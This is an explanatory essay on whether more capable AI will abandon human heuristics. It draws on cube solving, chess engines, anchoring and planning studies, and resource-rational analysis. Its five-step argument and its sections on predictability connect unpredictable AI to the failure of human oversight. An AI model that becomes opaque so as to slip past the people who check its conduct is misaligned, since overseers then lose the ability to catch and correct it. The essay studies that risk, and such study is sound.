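# Will more capable AI drop humanlike heuristics and become harder to predict?

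## The argument and the terms it uses

People make many decisions with heuristics, which are rules that leave out some of the information or computation a full answer would need. One school of thought in psychology holds that people use heuristics because their time and brainpower are limited, and that doing so is sensible. An AI system can have far more time and computing power. If it does not need human shortcuts, people who predict its behaviour by imagining what they would do in its place may be wrong. That worry rests on several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. The Rubik's cube is a convenient example for introducing them because people and machines both solve it and anyone can count the moves.

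The fastest human solvers mostly use CFOP. They build a cross on one face, fill in the first two layers, turn the last layer's pieces the right way up and then move those pieces into place. Each stage is a subgoal, and solvers complete most of them with memorised sequences of turns. According to *Structured Task Solving via Modular Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a robotics paper, the method is designed for speed rather than few moves, and a world-class solve takes around 50. In 2010 Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues proved that any of the cube's 43 quintillion positions can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. According to their page, *God's Number is 20*, the methods a person can memorise typically need more than 40.

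Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, draws a lesson about minds from this gap. The human method costs extra turns but fits in a short booklet. The shortest solutions, he writes, have little underlying structure and sit in "a gigantic lookup table", which leaves a person nothing to grasp except the moves themselves. (The table is a simplification. Rokicki and colleagues never worked out the shortest solution for every position. They needed only some solution of 20 moves or fewer, which a desktop computer could find about ten thousand times faster.)

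The gap is weaker evidence about human minds than it looks, though. Competitions also have a fewest-moves event, for which the World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations* (2025) allow 60 minutes. Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* lists the record as an average of 19.33 moves over three solves, set by Wong Chong Wen of Singapore in March 2026. Most positions need 17 or 18. So people use the 50-move routine because they are solving for speed, and the best solvers stop using it when they have an hour to think.

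Not all machines solve the cube in an inhuman way. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCube, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward instead of copying examples. DeepCube received a reward only for reaching the solved cube. It learned, among other things, a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For any scrambled cube, this policy gives a probability to each of the twelve possible quarter-turns. DeepCube combines the policy with search, which means trying out sequences of moves before choosing one.

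DeepCube's running times also show why "more computation" is ambiguous. Training computation is the processing used to make the system, which for DeepCube took 44 hours and about 8 billion cubes. Deciding computation is the processing the finished system uses on each case, which for DeepCube took a median of ten minutes per cube. An older program that always finds the shortest solution relies much more on search, and it took more than six days to solve one of the test cubes.

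DeepCube solved every cube, with a median of 30 moves, counting a half-turn as two. By that count, every cube can be solved in at most 26. McAleer and colleagues found strategies in its solutions like those of the best speed-cubers. In each of the 14 most common three-move sequences, DeepCube made a turn, made a different turn, and then undid the first. No person had taught it this pattern, which moves a few chosen pieces and leaves the others in place, so it is useful to any solver, whatever its limits. Some of what looks like human habit may therefore come from the structure of the problem.

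### Five steps from human limits to failed oversight

Griffiths supplies the first half of the argument, in a more cautious form than the one below. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Human heuristics answer to human limits.
2. AI systems have other limits, and mostly looser ones.
3. So AI systems will drop those heuristics as they grow more capable.
4. People predict one another by assuming shared ways of thinking.
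5. So people will fail to predict capable AI systems, and oversight that rests on prediction will fail too.

**Human limits.** Griffiths names three limits on human minds: a short life in which to learn, a single brain with fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human cognition as the best use of limited computation. A resource-rational mind stops thinking when the likely gain no longer justifies the time and effort. This view reinterprets much of what psychologists call cognitive bias, a regular departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality, as a result of using limited computation well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects examples. People overrate the chance of extreme events, and a mind that can consider only a few possibilities may do well to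 sample those that matter most. People also act from habit, which spares them planning when time is short. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) compares this view with an older tradition that treats heuristics mainly as a source of predictable error. The two are compatible, since a heuristic can be worth using and still produce predictable errors. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on people, especially those that vary the time or effort thinking takes and test whether people's heuristics change.

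**Looser limits for machines.** The facts mostly support the argument's claim that machines have looser limits than people. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated games, much of it through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Engineers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

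Computers have looser limits than people, but they are still limited. The 2010 cube proof took about 35 years of processor time, and the team still had to split the problem into about two billion smaller ones that would each fit in a computer's memory. Griffiths himself gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which would face much the same constraints as a person and might come to resemble one.

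The claim that more capable AI will drop humanlike heuristics is the step in the argument most open to doubt. Griffiths argues that subgoals result from limited computation, and that a system with enough computation can plan all the way to the end. He cites Go experts who found some of the newer programs' play alien because the experts could not identify the goal behind a given move. He concludes only that systems without human constraints "might be expected" to lack some human traits. A particular system may keep those traits for reasons unrelated to limited resources.

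*Heuristic Reasoning in AI* separates two ways an AI system could come by a heuristic. It may use the rule as an instrument to save effort, and learn cues for when a fuller analysis is worthwhile. Or it may pick up the rule by imitating human data, in which case it could apply the rule everywhere, whether or not it is needed. As computation becomes more plentiful, a system has less reason to use effort-saving rules, but there is no obvious effect on imitated rules, which language models could pick up because they learn from human writing. Researchers can test the difference with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because these models use much more computation to decide than a model that answers at once.

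Go and chess programs trained through self-play offer a cleaner test because they have no human examples to imitate. Games with partners are a less clean test, because a program that must cooperate with people benefits from keeping human conventions. A system may also replace human shortcuts with its own, in which case it would still rely on heuristics and be no easier to predict.

**How people predict.** Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and ways of thinking. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (2019) says this ability lets people model one another, but that people lack it for AI and AI lacks it for people. Shared limits also make people easier to predict. A blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that each person finds certain kinds of behaviour easy and would struggle to act entirely differently,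 so friends can rely on one another to act in character.

People can also predict a mind unlike their own by learning how it works. In a talk on Edge, a researcher on resource rationality describes working out what his small children want, although they run on "an entirely different mode of computation". He builds a model of how a toddler's mind works and uses it to infer the motive behind odd actions. Computational versions of this reasoning are called inverse planning. If people can learn a model of a toddler, they may be able to learn one of a machine. Psychological studies of how people explain behaviour are relevant here, as are cases where people explain programs in the same way.

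**Failed prediction and failed oversight.** Oversight is human checking of an AI's conduct to catch and correct what is wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, warn that algorithms approach problems so differently from people that their choices may be uninterpretable, or even dangerous for a person to follow. Yet much checking needs no prediction. A person can see that a Rubik's cube is solved without understanding the 20-move solution. Prediction matters when the result is hard to judge by looking, because a reviewer with limited time must then know where mistakes are likely. Experiments in which people try to predict a model's answers or find its errors test this most directly.

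The argument also has a gap, because losing heuristics makes an agent harder to predict only if whatever replaces them is harder to predict. Perfect play at noughts and crosses, for example, uses no heuristics, and a child can learn to predict it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explicitly makes an exception for simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play, in which case no agent can surprise them by playing better.

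### Actions, outcomes and errors

Suppose a novice sits down against a strong chess engine. She cannot name its next move. She knows that it will beat her. And she has no idea in which positions it would go wrong. These are three separate facts about what she can predict:

- **Action predictability** is how well an observer foresees the agent's next act.
- **Outcome predictability** is how well the observer foresees the result the agent will bring about.
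- **Error predictability** is how well the observer foresees where the agent will fail.

Greater capability can push the first two in opposite directions. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot always predict them. She can still be confident that Deep Blue will win, because she knows its goal and how well it plays.

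The essay then imagines an opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn the novice writes down how likely she thinks each Deep Blue move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. She therefore assigns the same probabilities to each opponent's next move, but has very different expectations about the final result. A strange move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something she missed, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably just bad, and she should expect to win sooner. Her confidence about the outcome therefore depends on what she knows of the opponent's goal and skill rather than on her guesses about single moves, and it would be unfounded if she were wrong about the goal or the skill. In chess the goal is written in the rules, which is rarely the case elsewhere.

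Errors follow neither pattern. A stronger engine makes fewer of them, but those that remain can occur in positions where a novice wouldn't think to look. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of chess programs, includes a position in which White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, a bishop and many pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind Black's own pawns, and the game is a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world, misjudged the position. The paper's tentative explanation is that engines become unreliable once one side's advantage in pieces passes some threshold. An expert who knows about locked positions could have guessed that Stockfish would have trouble there, but the novice who was right about the outcome of her own game could not.

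"Harder to predict" therefore always means harder for an observer with particular knowledge and tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this qualification when it says that the makers of superhuman chess programs give up the ability to predict exact moves "without machine aid". They may recover much of that ability by running a second copy of the program on the same settings. How well human moves can be predicted also depends on the program predicting them, even when the players are equally skilled and fallible. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that existing chess engines, though strong, predict human moves poorly. A network called Maia, which learned from human games and does no search, predicts them much better, and its makers can tune it to players of a chosen skill.

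## How limited computation produces human heuristics

The claim that people use heuristics because their ability to compute is limited goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who objected in the 1950s to models in which people compare every option and pick the best. He gave the counterexample of chess, where a player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ ways the game could continue to be sure of the best move. Simon proposed that people take the first option that is good enough, a heuristic he called satisficing, and he called rational choice within such limits bounded rationality. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble she checks is between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

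Simon left open how to work out which shortcut is best. Many psychologists later used "bounded rationality" without specifying the limits they had in mind, and Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mental processes fit an idea that vague. In 1995 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a more exact version called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Even a very slow machine can meet this standard, because the comparison includes only programs it can run. Psychologists then applied this standard to the human brain. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum called the approach computational rationality in 2015, and resource-rational analysis is a version of the same idea.

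### Counting the cost of thinking

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, ranks actions. For each action *a*, one lists the possible outcomes *o*, multiplies the utility of each outcome (how good it is for the person) by its probability if she takes that action, and adds up the results:

best action = the *a* that maximises Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

Nothing in this formula depends on who does the sum or how long it takes. Resource-rational analysis ranks ways of thinking instead:

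best computation = the *c* that maximises E[u(result) | *c*] − E[cost(*c*)]

Here *c* is a way of reaching a decision, such as a heuristic, that the person's brain can carry out. The term u(result) is the utility of what happens after the action *c* leads to. E is an average over the possibilities, since nobody knows in advance how a line of thought will turn out. The term cost(*c*) is the value of what the person could have achieved by spending the same time and attention on something else.

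If thinking took no time or effort and the brain could carry out any computation, the two formulas would yield the same action. When thinking does take time or effort, they can yield different actions. A person should then think differently when she is in a hurry, even if her wants and beliefs stay the same, a prediction experimenters can test.

When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they tend to pick each option about as often as it pays, although they would do better to learn which pays more often and always pick that one. This habit looks foolish under expected-utility theory but makes more sense on this account. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Vul and others, which assumes that people decide by imagining how each option might turn out. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, the best number of imagined trials is one,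 and deciding on one trial produces exactly this matching. Higher stakes justify more imagined trials, and in experiments people pick the better option more consistently as the money at stake grows.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the search for the best computation, so people can usually make a decision with a simple rule that has worked before. This is their reply to the objection that finding the best computation looks harder than the original problem, and that someone who had to compare every way of thinking before each decision would never decide anything.

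The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory's claim. Experience is limited, and storing a separate rule for every situation and choosing among them would take too much memory and computation. Lieder and Griffiths therefore relax the formula to require only the best rule given the information a person has about her surroundings from evolution and experience. They add that she may need heuristics for choosing among her heuristics. On this version, human rules should work well in familiar situations but may work badly in strange ones. They also write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

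### Anchoring, step by step

The most detailed application of the theory concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have been thinking about (the anchor) and adjust it, but not far enough.

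Lieder (2017), working with Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, asked whether stopping too soon could be the best use of a person's time. Their paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, models an estimate as a series of small steps:

1. The person starts at the anchor.
2. She thinks of a small random change to her current estimate.
3. If the new number seems more likely than the old one, given what she knows, she adopts it. If it seems less likely, she adopts it only some of the time. For example, she adopts a number that seems half as likely on half of the occasions.
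4. She repeats this for a certain number of rounds and reports where she has ended up.

Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from probability distributions that are too complicated to handle directly. After enough rounds the starting point stops mattering. Until then, each round removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap. If *a* is the anchor, *x* is the correct value and *r* is the share of the gap that survives one round, then after *t* rounds:

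average estimate ≈ *r*ᵗ × *a* + (1 − *r*ᵗ) × *x*

The benefit of each round therefore shrinks, while each round takes the same amount of time. As an invented example that ignores the randomness, suppose the anchor is 100 units from the truth and each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first round improves the estimate by 10 units, the tenth by about 4 and the twentieth by little more than 1. If the person values the time a round takes as much as a 2-unit reduction in error, she should stop after 16 rounds, with her estimate still off by about 19 units on the anchor's side of the truth. If her time becomes twice as valuable, she should stop after 9 rounds and accept an error of about 39 units.

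In this model, the bias is the part of the error that was not worth removing. The model also explains why the same person starting from the same anchor can reach different estimates, because the steps are random. Stopping early therefore leaves some systematic error, which repeats across attempts, and some variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.

Lieder does not claim that the brain runs this particular algorithm. The main predictions depend only on each further step bringing diminishing returns, which is also true of many other step-by-step methods.

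### Fitting the model to earlier experiments

Lieder compared the model with published results. In a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, half the participants saw a low anchor and half a high one before estimating each of 15 quantities. The two groups' estimates differed on average by 48% of the distance between the anchors, compared with 53% in the model. In other experiments, people supplied their own anchors. For instance, many Americans asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest think of 212°F and adjust downwards. The adjustments covered 81% of the distance to the right answer, both in the experiments and in the model.

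The model may also explain why paying people to be accurate sometimes fails. Early studies found that money reduced anchoring when people came up with the anchor themselves, but usually not when the experimenter supplied it. Some psychologists concluded that the two kinds of anchoring had different causes. In the model, people who are paid for accuracy go through more rounds of adjustment in both cases, but they are usually less certain about the quantity when the experimenter supplies the anchor. When many numbers seem equally likely, a step in the wrong direction is almost as acceptable as a step in the right one, so extra rounds do little to reduce anchoring. Telling people which way to adjust should make money more effective, and an experiment by Simmons and others in 2010 found that it does.

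The most relevant comparison between Lieder's model and human behavior uses an experiment in which Epley and Gilovich had some people hold eight letters in memory while they estimated. These participants adjusted by 72% of the distance to the right answer, and the others by 101%. The model gives 83% and 102%, respectively, but Lieder estimated the penalty for an adjustment separately for each group. The penalty for one adjustment was 0.003% of the penalty for error without the letters and 4.58% with them, or about 1,500 times more.

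Lieder set both costs to the values that brought the model closest to the data, and nobody measured either one. The main criticism of resource-rational analysis is that this kind of freedom makes it unfalsifiable. If a researcher can set the cost of thinking after seeing what people did, almost any behaviour can come out as optimal. The procedure Lieder and Griffiths recommend adds to the suspicion. Researchers define the problem, assume what mental operations are available and what they cost, derive the best strategy, and compare it with the data. If it doesn't match, they revise the assumptions and try again.

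The anchoring model is a little less flexible than this suggests. It used one step size and two costs for all seven questions, and still accounted for 93% of the variation between questions in how much the letters mattered. Lieder also reused the values fitted to the 1995 experiment to simulate a study in which people estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after seeing a number based on their telephone number. The model correctly predicted that estimates would rise in a straight line with the anchor, although its prediction for the highest anchor was too extreme.

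### Setting the costs in advance

A better test sets the penalties for time and error before anyone makes an estimate. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) did this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Online participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the moment a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when he would leave. They had no deadline and could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither.

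In the first experiment, 24 participants whose answers passed the checks started from their own guesses. In the second, 43 participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a time the experimenters supplied. Participants predicted an average delay of 12 minutes after seeing a late time and 10 minutes after seeing an early one, so the supplied time acted as an anchor. The table shows how far people adjusted, as a share of the distance from the anchor to the correct time.

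| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. The differences between rows are better evidence than the percentages, because the buses' delays were partly random and even an ideal forecaster would have missed the true time and seemed to adjust too little.

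The results support the idea that anchoring depends on the cost of thinking. They are weaker evidence that people choose the best possible amount of thinking, because many theories predict that people will try harder when accuracy is rewarded. Lieder and colleagues tested only two levels of each cost, and they acknowledge that people might switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change.

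### Can the theory be wrong?

The evidence for resource-rational analysis is stronger when it predicts a heuristic that nobody has yet described. Lieder and Griffiths report one such case, from an experiment in which people choose between bets. A table lists the possible events with their probabilities, and participants must click on a cell to see what a bet pays if that event happens. The researchers used a computer to work out the best strategy for different versions of the task, taking into account the effort of gathering information. When the stakes were low and one event was much more likely than the rest, the computer produced a rule that psychologists had not proposed before. The rule is to check only what each bet pays for the most likely event, one bet at a time, and take the first that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule specifically in the situations where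 it was the best strategy.

Some of the theory's predictions have also been wrong. In one common laboratory task, people watch moving dots and decide whether more are going left or right. They can earn more by answering quickly, but they also need to be right. People in these experiments gather more evidence than they would if they were maximizing their earnings per second, although psychologists had often concluded that people think too little before deciding. A researcher could still call this behavior optimal by assuming it has some other advantage or drawback, but would then need independent evidence for that assumption.

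Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to stop revising a resource-rational model once its assumptions about mental limits are realistic, even if people's behaviour still differs substantially from the predicted optimum. The researchers then conclude that people are not fully resource-rational in that task. Lieder and Griffiths describe the approach as a method for turning assumptions about the mind into exact models, and say they do not intend it as a finished theory of thought.

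That answers only part of the objection. Experiments can refute a particular model, with its assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, but no single experiment can refute the general idea that people use their minds well, because another model with different assumptions is always possible. The argument about AI depends more on a weaker claim, that heuristics respond to the time and effort thinking takes. If they do, a change in that time or effort can change which heuristics an agent uses, whether or not people use theirs perfectly.

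### How far ahead people plan

Planning is a harder test than estimating a single number because each further step multiplies the possibilities. Lieder and Griffiths report research that compared people's planning with the best strategy a computer could derive, again taking into account the time spent thinking. People achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. An observer who assumed optimal planning would therefore have predicted people's overall performance much better than what they would consider next.

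*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied how planning changes with skill, using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so strong players have plenty of room to look ahead.

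The researchers modelled each player as a searcher who relies on heuristics. The model scores a position by counting small patterns of pieces, some worth more than others. It then searches ahead along the most promising line of play, dropping moves that look poor. It also misses some patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. After being fitted to part of a player's games, the model predicted 41% of that player's other moves, far more than random guessing among the empty squares would. Thirty people who knew the game watched short stretches of play and judged whether humans or the model had produced them. They were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

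Thirty other participants played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth, meaning the length of the main line of play in the fitted model, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at judging each pattern's value. Among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, depth grew by a little under one move over those games. These players started out worse at judging the patterns' value, and they improved.

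Estimates of planning depth depend on the model, since nobody can observe a plan directly. It estimates that players plan four to six moves ahead, more than they report, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. Making the search stop earlier lowered the estimates, but depth still rose with practice.

As a check, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth rose by about 0.04 moves for each extra second, or roughly 0.6 of a move between the shortest and longest limits, as one would expect if planning takes time. But people did not play any better with more time. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

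Players planned further with experience even though they moved faster in later sessions. A memory test suggested a possible reason. Experts were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to judge positions, and van Opheusden and colleagues propose that recognising these patterns more accurately lets experts judge more positions per second. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long dispute about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. If the proposal is right, better pattern recognition makes looking ahead faster. Resource-rational analysis would then predict deeper planning, although the study did not test whether players had chosen the best depth.

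Chess provides evidence that people spend their thinking where it is most useful. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found that players think longer in positions where further thought is more useful, and that this tendency is greater in stronger players.

This evidence doesn't show whether experts give up heuristics as they improve. In four-in-a-row, players got better by looking further ahead and overlooking less, while still judging positions by simple patterns and ignoring moves that looked poor. But the researchers fitted a model with these shortcuts to both beginners and experienced players, so the estimates of depth and attention would not have revealed whether some players had replaced the shortcuts with a different way of thinking.

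## What happens to heuristics when computation becomes cheap

If people use heuristics because thinking takes time and effort, reducing that time and effort should change what they do. Suppose an agent must choose between two options and earns 1 point for picking the better one. It cannot see which is better, but it can imagine how the choice might turn out, and each imagined trial favours the better option 70% of the time. The agent runs an odd number of trials and goes with the majority. With three trials, it picks the better option if all three favour it (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 0.784.

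The table shows the agent's average earnings after it pays for its trials, at three prices per trial. The best result at each price is in bold.

| Trials | Accuracy | Price 0.1 | Price 0.02 | Price 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | **0.60** | 0.68 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.34 | **0.737** | 0.827 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.734 | 0.860 |
| 23 | 0.98 | −1.32 | 0.52 | **0.933** |

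When each trial takes a lot of computation, the agent should decide after one. If a trial takes a fiftieth as much, the agent should run 23, which reduces its share of wrong choices from 30% to about 2%. This also makes the agent easier to predict, because someone who knows which option is better can predict its choice 70% of the time when it runs one trial and about 98% of the time when it runs 23.

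The example adapts one from *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), in which thinking uses up time but nothing else. An agent has 100 seconds, needs one second to act, and earns $1 for each right answer. If it guesses every time, it makes 100 choices and earns about $50. If it spends a second on one imagined trial before each choice, it has time for only 50 choices and would have to get every one right to earn as much, so it should guess. How much the agent should think depends on how long a trial takes compared with acting, so a faster computer justifies more thought only if the agent's actions don't speed up by as much.

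If trials took no time, the agent should run infinitely many, but it could still be wrong. In the version by Vul and colleagues, the agent draws its trials from its own beliefs, so more trials help it use its evidence better but don't add to that evidence. If the evidence makes one option 70% likely to be better, the agent will be right 70% of the time with unlimited trials, compared with 58% with a single trial.

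The voting agent simply gives up its shortcut as thinking gets cheaper. That is one of four things that could happen to a heuristic:

- The agent sheds it, and the bias it caused shrinks.
- The agent keeps it, either because an exact answer is still too expensive or because the simple rule is more accurate.
- The agent replaces it with a shortcut that suits its own limits.
- The agent inherits it from people, without ever having needed it.

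### Shedding

Other models of human judgment also predict that people would drop heuristics if computation took less effort. In the invented anchoring example, someone stopped adjusting 19 units short of the truth. If each round of adjustment took a tenth as much effort, she would get to within 2 units.

This prediction assumes that more thinking reduces the error in question, and that the agent thinks for longer when thinking takes fewer resources. A machine may not think for longer, because training fits its habits to the conditions it was trained under, much as evolution and learning fitted human heuristics to the time and effort that thinking takes. If computation later takes fewer resources, the program may carry on as before unless it has learned to adjust or its developers retrain it.

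### Keeping a heuristic to save effort

For some problems, the number of possible answers grows so quickly with the problem's size that more computing power hardly helps. Simon's example is chess, and Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, think most interesting problems are like it. They give this as the reason AI engineers build heuristics into their programs. Vul and colleagues note that even six factors could influence one another in more than three million ways, and that there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. If each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the possibilities, a computer a million times faster can check every possibility for only about 20 more factors.

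A cleverer method might avoid checking them all. The best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the answer is no, there are problems that no computer can solve quickly and exactly in every case.

Until October 2026, people could also cite a more specific conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that capable agents will always need shortcuts. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must choose yes or no for many variables to satisfy a list of rules, each involving three of them. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for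 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method for which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

The practical case for shortcuts is much the same as before, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility until a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (rules), which is more than any computer could store.

Worst-case results are weak evidence about ordinary cases, which may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. But Vul and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that even adequate approximations to ideal reasoning from evidence can take too much computation.

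Computation costs money even when the problem is easy. A company that runs a language model pays for the processing behind every token, and a processor working on one question cannot work on another. When tokens get cheaper, the company may answer more questions instead of using more tokens on each. Even at the lowest price in the table, the voting agent stops after 23 trials and still makes some mistakes.

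The shortcuts may still differ from human ones. A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game has to stop somewhere, but it may not stop where a human player would.

### Keeping a heuristic because it is more accurate

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, even if gathering information and computing take no effort. They call these cases less-is-more effects. In their view, it is often wrong to describe a heuristic as a compromise that gives up some accuracy to save effort, as we have so far.

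Their main evidence comes from a 1999 comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, which used 20 sets of real data. A typical task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as the schools' writing scores. The researchers compared three methods:

- Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and treats them all as equally important.
- Take-the-best goes through the cues from the most reliable to the least, and decides on the first one that distinguishes the options.
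- Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses past cases to calculate a weight for every cue, allowing for overlap between them.

Regression fit the cases it had learned from better than the two simple rules did, but both rules predicted new cases better. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, and regression used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences at talks to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

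The explanation divides a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = (systematic error)² + variance + noise

Systematic error, which statisticians call bias, is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth when it learns separately from many samples of the same size. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

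A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so its systematic error is low. But it also fits chance features of the sample, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of different complexity to random samples of 30 observations. More complex curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other temperatures. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better there than a curve of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true one.

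More observations would have improved the complex curves, but more computation would not have, since a computer can already fit them almost instantly. This reason for keeping a heuristic therefore depends on how much data an agent has, and an agent with a huge amount of computation can still be short of data.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, dispute the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. They start from a version of regression that penalises large weights:

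chosen weights = those that minimise (squared error on past cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ acts like a stronger prior (a belief held before seeing the data) that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows which way each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the comparison between options matters, so the method ends up counting cues. It becomes tallying when the prior is infinitely strong and the data no longer affect the weights. Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best in a similar way, from a prior that plays down the overlap between cues.

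Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on the same 20 data sets, and one of medium strength predicted best every time, whatever the size of the training sample. They conclude that an agent should give doubtful information less weight instead of throwing it away. Their results also show how much the success of simple rules depends on a shortage of data. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than ordinary regression after 20 training cases, but worse after 100.

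This is a good reply to the strongest form of the less-is-more claim, but both sides agree on the point that matters most for AI, which is that when data are scarce, a method that favours a simple answer predicts better than one that fits every detail of the data. A system with plenty of computation could use a prior of medium strength, and would then behave much like a person using a heuristic when it had little evidence, and less so as evidence accumulated. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes one such method, which pulls the weights in a regression towards the answer a heuristic would give. Parpart and colleagues accept that pure heuristics may still be useful if the better methods take too much computation.

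Even systems that learn from enormous amounts of text can have little data on a particular matter. Griffiths gives the examples of cosmology and of software that has to adapt to a new user. Simple rules suit such cases well because an agent can make substantial progress in learning them from only a few examples, as Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found in *Learning From Small Samples*.

### Replacing human shortcuts

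A machine that needs shortcuts may need different ones from people, because the computations it can do and the resources each one takes are different. This may be true even if its shortcuts stop just as far short of an exact answer as people's do.

Griffiths traces different human traits to each of the three limits he describes. People have little time, so they need to learn from few examples. They have one brain each, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy the contents of their brains, so they need teaching and language. He remarks that being killed would matter less to a system that could pass on its data to another copy. Most machines face only some of these limits, so they may share some human traits and lack others.

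In his account of exploration, trying something new is more worthwhile when there will be many later chances to use what one learns, so people should explore more when they are young. By the same reasoning, a program that passes on its knowledge to later copies could have reason to keep exploring long after a person would have settled for what works. An observer who expected it to behave like an experienced person might mistake its experiments for errors.

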